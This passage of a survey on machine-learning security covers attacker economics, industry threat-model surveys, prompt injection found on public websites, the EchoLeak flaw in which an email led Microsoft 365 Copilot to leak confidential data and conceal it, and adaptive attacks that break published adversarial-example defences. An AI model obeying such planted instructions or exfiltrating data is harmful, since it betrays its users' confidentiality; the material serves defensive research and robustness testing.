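The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but the two of them took until the last day of the contest, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished in 12 days. The winners may therefore have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the third-placed entrant. The gap may be smaller, because the organisers recorded submissions rather than working hours, and nobody knows how much the winners did before day 31.

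The winners first planned to train a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries but probably less human work. They switched to using their expert knowledge of web pages when the public leaderboard showed a perfect score with only a few hundred queries. The fourth team's automated approach may have needed the least labour. A criminal who pays for programmers' time and gets queries free would probably prefer that approach, unless the target had something like Facebook's automation layer.

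A simple attack also succeeded in a malware contest in 2020. Entrants first submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware and raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless programs. Other entrants then modified 50 malicious programs to get past them. The best detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted. It combined signatures of known malware, machine learning and a component for spotting attackers probing it with queries. But the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program, a technique that was already well known.

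### Why attackers choose cheap methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that no defence is foolproof, so a security measure works by making attacks cost more than they are worth. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V to the attacker, the attacker's expected profit per attempt is pV − c.

Some invented figures show how this favours crude attacks. Suppose a phishing page earns $100 if it gets past a detector. Blurring the logo costs $1 and works 30% of the time, while an optimised image costs $50 and works 90% of the time. On a single attempt, the optimised image has the higher expected profit, $40 against $29. But a phisher with $50 to spend could put up 50 blurred pages instead and expect a profit of $1,450. Optimisation makes more sense for an attacker who gets only one chance, or who can spend the $50 once on a tool and then use it on thousands of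 pages.

In July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, and Battista Biggio, whose history of the field introduced the idea of proactive defence, debated on Twitter whether such tools are expensive. Berlin said that the hard part was the engineering needed to generate varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, not the optimisation. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Biggio replied that his group had wanted to show that some kinds of model were much less secure than others and needed improvement, and that it had never tried to bypass a whole antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think that both were right but had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about mass attacks, whereas many papers describe an attacker who acts rarely and carefully.

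Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include these costs. A designer would estimate an attack's likelihood from its cost and its benefit to the attacker, combine that with the damage it would do, and build a countermeasure only if the risk justified the expense. But the people who could prevent an attack may not be the ones who pay for it. If ransomware gets past a commercial detector and the customer pays the ransom, the detector's maker usually loses little, because the contract protects it, and it may even earn money by helping the customer recover. The maker could therefore rationally decide against a defence whose benefit to society would exceed its cost.

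### What researchers assume and what companies expose

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% focused on attacks, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images. Only 5% looked at malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers have an obvious motive. 20% experimented on a real deployed system, and none of those systems was invisible in the way Facebook's is.

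In 2019 fewer than 30% of the papers measured the cost of an attack or defence, but more than 60% did so in each of the next two years. Those that did usually measured the number of queries or the loss of accuracy, and often ignored the time and expertise of the people involved. Apruzzese and colleagues do not fault the individual papers. A researcher can reasonably study one image classifier, but the field will miss a lot if most researchers do the same.

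Practitioners have shown little interest in attacks on machine learning systems. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing to suggest a share near that. They cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to questions about such attacks, and a 2022 survey of hundreds of practitioners whose general view of countermeasures was "Why do so?" It is hard to know how much weight to give this indifference. Some practitioners may have considered the risk and judged it small, but in another survey many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

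A survey can avoid this problem by asking what outsiders can do to a company's models instead of what the company fears. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry such questions, then compared the answers with what the attacker needs in six much-studied attacks. The table gives the share of respondents who said third parties had the necessary access.

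| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data, and inputs to the finished model | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (was this record in the training data?) | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
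| Attribute inference (what was the training data like?) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

All six attacks were therefore possible in some cases, but those that need only ordinary use of a model were possible far more often. About a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to anything. The figures for poisoning and backdoors are probably too low, because an attacker can tamper with data at its source. Many companies that kept their final training data private had collected some of it from public sources, and 48.1% of respondents further trained third-party models, which could already contain backdoors.

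The researchers' assumptions about quantity matched practice less well. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents got a share in that range from public sources. The attacks in 8 of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (about 16%).

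This comparison makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no query limit. As Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Their advice to develop attacks that need fewer than 100 queries still makes sense, because such attacks would work on systems where current ones cannot.

Respondents who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suspect that access depends instead on factors such as a company's business model or industry. If so, many systems are hard to attack only because their owners had no commercial reason to give outsiders access, and they could become exposed when the business changes.

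The answers cover only the routes that practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. Grosse and colleagues also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their survey has little bearing on assistants that read web pages and email, where an outsider can reach the model by writing something it will later read.

### Planted instructions on the public web

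In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Searching for typical phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

The planted instructions the researchers found were mostly unsophisticated. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others tried to improve the summaries that assistants gave, to have their business recommended over competitors, or to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages asked for private data or told an agent to delete the user's files, but these too seemed to be experiments or pranks by individuals.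 They found no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google found that malicious instructions in an archive of web pages became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google found instructions addressed to AI agents but did not report any agent that obeyed them. AI News (2026) nevertheless soon described the findings as web pages "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

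*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, gives a more alarming account of similar material. One of its examples looks like serious fraud. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammers had tried several languages, encodings and ways of making text invisible, which would be hard to explain as a joke. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

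Because Unit 42 could seldom see whether an attack succeeded, it graded severity by what the attacker intended. A hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent that reads it has a database. Across all detections, the most common aim was to make an assistant produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

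Forcepoint, another security company, goes further beyond its evidence. For *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, its researcher Sewani searched live websites for a few well-known phrases and analysed ten results. One is an instruction for an assistant to write a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. A third mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking puzzles. Sewani nevertheless treats all ten as weapons and writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", without showing that any agent carried one out. Forcepoint later called the same texts "working attacks" in a guide that also recommends its own product. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* passed the claim on to a wider audience.

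Both companies sell protection against these attacks. That interest is more likely to affect what they call an attack and how dangerous they make it sound than whether the texts they report exist, which anyone could check by visiting the sites. Their collections also overlap. A site with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both, so adding up the cases from different reports would overstate the total.

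Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the phishing study. In March 2026 the company, which runs other people's programs on its network, found scripts containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection systems. Whoever wrote the instructions was targeting a particular defence, as the phishers were when they blurred their logos, but could address the detector in words.

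### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Searching the public web is a poor way to find attacks on a particular organisation, because an attacker can send the instructions directly. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw and sets out its threat model. The attacker wants confidential information from inside the organisation but has no account there and cannot query Copilot. They can only send an employee an email. The attack works if the employee keeps using Copilot for ordinary work, even if they never open an attachment or click on anything.

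The email contained instructions to Copilot worded as a normal business request to the recipient, and Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier did not flag them as an attack. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed the link format the researchers used. The employee's browser would then automatically try to load an image from that address, which would send the details to the attacker. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service.

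Plain language was enough to defeat the model and the classifier guarding it, but alone it would only have made Copilot write something odd in an answer to the employee. Getting data out of the company also required flaws in ordinary web software, and finding those took considerable skill. Estimates of the effort a prompt injection attack takes should include finding such flaws as well as writing an email.

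Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but it was carried out by researchers. Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, because the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the only visible sign might have been a broken image. Microsoft was better placed to look for traces, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

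### Attacks that leave no record

Most of the evidence about real attackers depends on someone noticing an attack, understanding it and choosing to publish. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A journalist describing a fraud might never use these specialist terms. A company that has lost money to an evasion attack also has little reason to tell anyone, particularly if the method still works.

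Web searches have a similar bias. Google and Sewani both started from well-known phrases, and the attackers who copy such phrases are likely to be the least careful. An instruction worded as skilfully as the Copilot email would have a good chance of escaping both searches, and if it were sent privately, it would not be on the web.

Published reports may also overrepresent unusual attacks, because a security company has more reason to write about a striking new threat than about another thousand fake accounts. These sources therefore cannot give a reliable estimate of how common sophisticated attacks are. They do show that simple attacks are plentiful and that some work well enough for attackers to keep using them.

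### When plain language is enough

Prompt injection exploits a basic weakness of language models, and the attacker needs only to write a sentence. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote before assistants based on language models were in wide use, when it was still reasonable to think that attacks on a model's own weaknesses took a lot of work and that practical attacks were easy ways around the model.

The prediction that attackers will prefer simple methods has held up well. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the techniques for getting a model to comply were social engineering, such as claiming authority or presenting the request as a test. Exploiting a model's weaknesses this way takes little work, so difficulty is no longer a reason for companies to give them a low priority.

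That conclusion was already doubtful in 2022. Blurring a logo takes little effort, but it works because image classifiers and text readers handle blurred images badly. This is as much a weakness of the model as any found by following a gradient. The phishing study compared low-effort methods with high-effort ones, so it did not show that attackers avoid attacking the model.

Until recently, prompt injection was easy to attempt but hard to profit from. Google's researchers point out that even when attackers gained influence over an AI system, it often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Newer agents are more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work with agents. Google therefore expects prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication.

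Attackers of commercial assistants also have an advantage over Facebook's spammers, because they can often rehearse in private. A spammer gets confusing feedback from a system that nobody outside the company can inspect. An attacker of a widely sold assistant can often buy a subscription, set up an account with invented files, and practise until the attack works. The work of rehearsing can then be spread over every customer who uses the same product.

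## How does an attack tailored to a defence break it?

An attacker who can test attacks on a copy of a product can also study its defences and design an attack to get around them. Researchers do the same when they test a published defence, usually with full access to the model. Most of their experience comes from image classifiers, where an attack is a short calculation and anyone can check whether it worked.

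### Projected gradient descent

In the standard problem, the attacker looks for the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) for an image x with correct label y. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, so the attacker can't try every combination. An attacker with white-box access can instead compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. Software for training networks already does this kind of calculation by *backpropagation*, working backwards through the network from its output.

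Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most popular white-box attack. It has five steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α, up or down, whichever increases the loss.
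4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, and check whether the label has changed.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

A reader can follow the method by hand using an input of two numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Suppose a classifier has weights (2, −1), so its score is 2x₁ − x₂, and a positive score means the right answer. The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.4. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.2 and uses the negative of the score as the loss. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) everywhere, so each step lowers the first number and raises the second. With α = 0.04, five steps take the input to (0.1, 0.4), where the score is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. This is the lowest score the attacker can reach, because the permitted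 changes can reduce the score by at most 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6.

### A defence that rounds its inputs

Suppose the defender rounds each number to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it, hoping to remove small changes. Rounding leaves the original input unchanged, but the score now stays flat and then jumps as the input varies. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and a defender who ran it would see the attack fail completely. However, the input (0.1, 0.4) still scores −0.2, because rounding does not alter it.

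An attacker who knows about the rounding can treat it as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, but only when computing gradients. The attacker rounds the input, runs the classifier on it, takes the gradient at the rounded point, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded input. The attack then proceeds as before.

| Step | Input | Score without rounding | Rounded input | Score with rounding |
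|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.40 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.26, 0.24) | 0.28 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.22, 0.28) | 0.16 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.18, 0.32) | 0.04 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.14, 0.36) | −0.08 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.10, 0.40) | −0.20 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 |

The first step does not change the defended score, but the attacker continues because the borrowed gradient still gives a direction. Both versions of the classifier give the wrong answer at step 4, so the rounding adds no security here.

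This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient masking is occasionally deliberate, but more often designers have done it unknowingly and taken the failure of PGD as evidence that their model was robust.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their input, was an early case of accidental masking. The last step of most classifiers, the softmax, turns class scores (the *logits*, z) into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature T to this step: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, and sets T back to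 1 before deploying the second network.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method stopped two well-known attacks. The same month, Carlini and Wagner explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why such attacks failed and how to repair one of them.

Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the designer sets T back to 1, these logits enter the softmax undivided. On Carlini and Wagner's networks for handwritten digits, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. If the right class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 200, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the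 probability as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a longer paper by the same pair, traces the failure of several other attacks to this effect.

Carlini and Wagner's main change was to divide the logits by T again before computing gradients. A lead of 200 becomes 2, which gives the runner-up a probability of about 12%. Dividing every logit by the same number does not change which one is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. Distillation had cut the original attack's success rate to 0.45%. With this and two other small changes, the rate rose to 96.4%, and the attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack also succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though it had been tuned for distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an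 attack fails before treating the failure as evidence of security.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same accident in networks trained on images from paper ballots. Nobody had meant to defend these networks, but they were so confident in their predictions that the gradient calculation failed numerically and returned zeros. The attack worked once it used a different loss function.

### Ten detectors

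Since networks kept misclassifying adversarial examples, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know the detector was there, because the original tests had used weak attacks. All ten failed against an attacker who knew about them.

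To evade a detector, an image must make the classifier give the wrong label without raising an alarm. Gradient methods need a single quantity to optimise, so the attacker has to combine these two conditions. Where the detector was a neural network with an output D(x) that is positive for suspected attacks, Carlini and Wagner added an imaginary "adversarial" class to the classifier and gave it the score (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x), where the Zⱼ are the logits of the ordinary classes. This score is the highest of all the classes when D(x) is positive, and falls below the top ordinary class when D(x) is negative. Any image that the combined classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class therefore evades the detector and is mislabelled by the original classifier, so the attacker can run an ordinary attack on the combination.

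One detector caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when attackers did not know about it. The combined attack evaded it every time, and the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Another detector used a statistical method to find patterns that were common in attacked MNIST digits but rare in normal ones. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks made them slightly positive, so the detector had in effect learned to check the border. An attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 had no such difference to detect.

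The hardest detector to beat switched off random parts of the network, classified the image many times, and flagged it if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the imaginary-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a moderately successful defence. They found that their objective varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to handle, so they replaced it with the sum of the ordinary attack losses over several copies of the network, each with random parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a change five times larger than for an undefended network, but the change was still invisible. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

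### Two general remedies

By 2018 attackers had several such tricks, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) turned them into general methods. The paper identified three ways a defence's design can spoil gradients: a step such as rounding that has no useful gradient, randomness, and a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

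For a step without a useful gradient, they use a differentiable stand-in. Suppose a defence applies a cleaning step g to the image before the classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). Cleaning should leave an image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attacker did this with the rounding defence. If g changes its input a lot, the attacker instead looks for a smooth function that resembles g and uses its gradient. In both cases, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass through the network and uses the substitute only on the backward pass, when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They found that using the substitute on both passes was much less effective and sometimes did not work at all.

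Randomness calls for averaging. If a defence applies a random transformation t to each image, a gradient computed from one draw may point in a direction that is useless for the next. The attacker instead aims to fool the classifier on average, and estimates the gradient from n draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), can work with few random draws. Against a defence that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 0%. The defence's designers had tested it against an attack that took a single step based on a single draw.

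For very long computations, the attacker can either use a stand-in or rewrite the problem in terms of variables whose gradients behave well.

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper set. The table lists four of these defences, with the share of images each classified correctly under attack.

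| Defence | Problem for the attacker | Published accuracy | Accuracy under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing each pixel value with a row of on-off values ("thermometer encoding") | No useful gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar transformations | No useful gradient; randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
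| Moving the image towards a more probable one with a generative model | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the resizing defence dismissed an attack that averaged over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling the random choices. They counted it as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, and it still succeeded on every image.

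Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, and this version reportedly classified 80% of images correctly under attack. The tailored attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Adversarial training is only as effective as the attack that generates its examples, and here that attack was weak. The original paper had already reported that adversarial examples copied from a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while its white-box attack left accuracy at 80%. A strong white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the copied examples did.

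The two papers whose claims survived both used adversarial training without hiding gradients. One claimed only about 16% accuracy, because its designers had already tested it against a strong attack.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any had done so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this testing had worked, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from the three main machine learning conferences and got around all of them using only known techniques. They contacted every team of designers, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

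Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they chose the defences before attacking any of them, and reported every result. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

*k-Winners-Take-All* was meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. In each layer of the network, only the k largest values pass through and the rest become zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the largest, so the output jumps erratically, and the gradient is correct only in an extremely small neighbourhood. The paper reported that an adversarially trained version classified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

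The defence's designers had assumed that black-box attacks are always weaker than gradient attacks, so a model on which gradients fail must be hard to attack. The one black-box method they tried, which they called the strongest available, was to attack a separately trained copy and transfer the results. Transferred attacks often fail because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network directly. At each step they added random noise to the image 20,000 times and estimated the average slope across the neighbourhood, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. A network of the same type keeps its accuracy above 40% with adversarial training alone, so the defence had made the model much less secure.

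*The Odds are Odd* is a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. It adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. For each class i other than the predicted class y, it measures how far i catches up with y on average:

E[z(x + noise)ᵢ − z(x + noise)ᵧ] + (z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ).

The detector rejects an image if the total is too high for any class. The first term is large when noise often changes the classifier's answer, and the second is large when the classifier is unusually confident. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

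The designers wrongly assumed that all adversarial examples share the quirks of those that standard attacks produce. PGD keeps increasing the loss after it has fooled the classifier, so its images get abnormally confident answers and have a large second term. Attacks that minimise the change to the image stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer back, so their images have a large first term. The designers had also combined PGD with averaging over the noise, which removed the fragility to noise but not the excess confidence.

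An attacker can avoid both quirks by making the attacked image's logits resemble those of an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and altered the attacked image x′ to minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖², the squared distance between their logits. The classifier then gave the wrong answer with normal confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged more genuine images than attacks.

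Even careful designers could test their defence with too weak an attack. Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of the thirteen defences, which uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, to withstand their attacks. Its designers had written a sensible attack, but it tried to fool every detector except the one for the correct class. It needed to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier gave, so it wasted part of its limited change to the image on the others. An attack aimed at one wrong class at a time cut the defence's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

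### Warning signs and rules for testing

Several tests can reveal a faulty attack without the need to invent a better one. They rely on the principle that giving an attacker more power should never make the attack less successful. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a designer suspicious.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single step beats an attack with many steps | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
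| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Gradients should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger ε does not increase success | The attacker can still use every smaller change |
| With no limit on the change, some attacks still fail | The attacker could replace the whole image |

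A defence that combined several networks with error-correcting codes failed the last of these tests. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5) can turn every image the same grey. No classifier can then exceed about 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten equally common classes. Yet the defence's designers published a graph showing nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, and cited it as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found an unstable calculation in the code, removed it, and reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

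An attack also needs time to converge, meaning to reach the point where further steps make no difference. For another of the thirteen defences, the designers had reported 48.4% accuracy after running PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of attack reduced it to 0%. For this reason Athalye and colleagues object to threat models that limit the attacker's computing time. They argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. People who defend whole systems often take the opposite view, because extra effort can make a real attack unprofitable. But a ten-step limit reflects only how long the designers chose to run the attack, so it doesn't show what a real attack would cost.

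Designers should also combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Carlini and Wagner ask designers of detectors to report the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because a detector that rejects every input also catches every attack.

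*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist, which recommends using adaptive attacks, trying different kinds of attack, and checking that they have converged. These tests can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One looked strong when the attacker computed gradients through the compression, but failed when the attacker used a stand-in for the compression. Another, which produced more realistic images, held up against both attacks. Attacks on it usually worked best with true gradients, as expected if the defence was not hiding them.

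Outsiders can apply these rules only if they can run the defence. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the designers had not released code. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all thirteen defences they studied. But published code does not always work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers on defences with public code and could run 46 of them after a few hours' effort on each. Most of the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

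### AutoAttack

Following the rules takes skill, and designers have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that begin with large steps to explore, halve the step size when progress slows, and restart from the best image found so far.

One of these versions also replaces the usual loss, which fails when logits are very large, as they were in distilled networks. In its simplest form the new loss is

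−(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where zᵧ is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so a network cannot mask its gradients simply by producing bigger numbers.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes parts of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

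Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for the other, its result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. In the most extreme case, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Most of the adversarially trained models lost only a few points. Other researchers adopted AutoAttack as a common benchmark, and much of the evidence on how robustness scores have changed over the years depends on it.

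AutoAttack's inventors recommended it only as a minimum test. Against the defence k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack left 18.5% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.16% for the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence, although the two teams may have tested different copies of the model. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose which attacks to combine. They tested the resulting combination on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking, and found lower robust accuracy than anyone had before for 29 of them.

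A fixed set of attacks also cannot cover every new kind of defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as unresolved. It cites defences that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Earlier evaluations of these defences had computed the gradients incorrectly.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Language models are making that less true. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to break it. The best agent broke 21% of the defences that used real research code. In the later conference version, with newer models, a group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. *Claudini*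 (2026) reports that agents have since invented algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

### Failed attacks and proofs

Even a very thorough search gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, as the rounding example shows. If the attacker may change each number by only 0.1, the original classifier's score cannot fall below 0.4 − 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.1, and the same holds after rounding. PGD fails because no adversarial example exists. With a limit of 0.2, an adversarial example does exist for the rounded version, but PGD still fails to find it. An experimenter would record a failed attack in both cases, and could tell them apart only by understanding the classifier or finding a better attack.

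*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a new defence against black-box attackers who estimate gradients by making small changes to an image and watching the model's scores. Earlier defences added noise to the scores, which attackers could average away. The new one shifts the scores in a consistent direction, so averaging does not remove the error. It did better than two older defences against averaging and against an attack that reverses direction when progress stalls. Those are reasonable tests, but both methods come from earlier papers, and an attacker who worked out how the scores were being shifted might be able to correct for it.

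A proof of robustness takes one line of arithmetic for the two-number classifier, but deep networks need special training or a great deal of computation. Croce and Hein tested one network for handwritten digits whose designers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe from any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples for 93.96% of the images. The true share of safe images must lie between these two figures, so the attack missed at most 0.64% of the test images.

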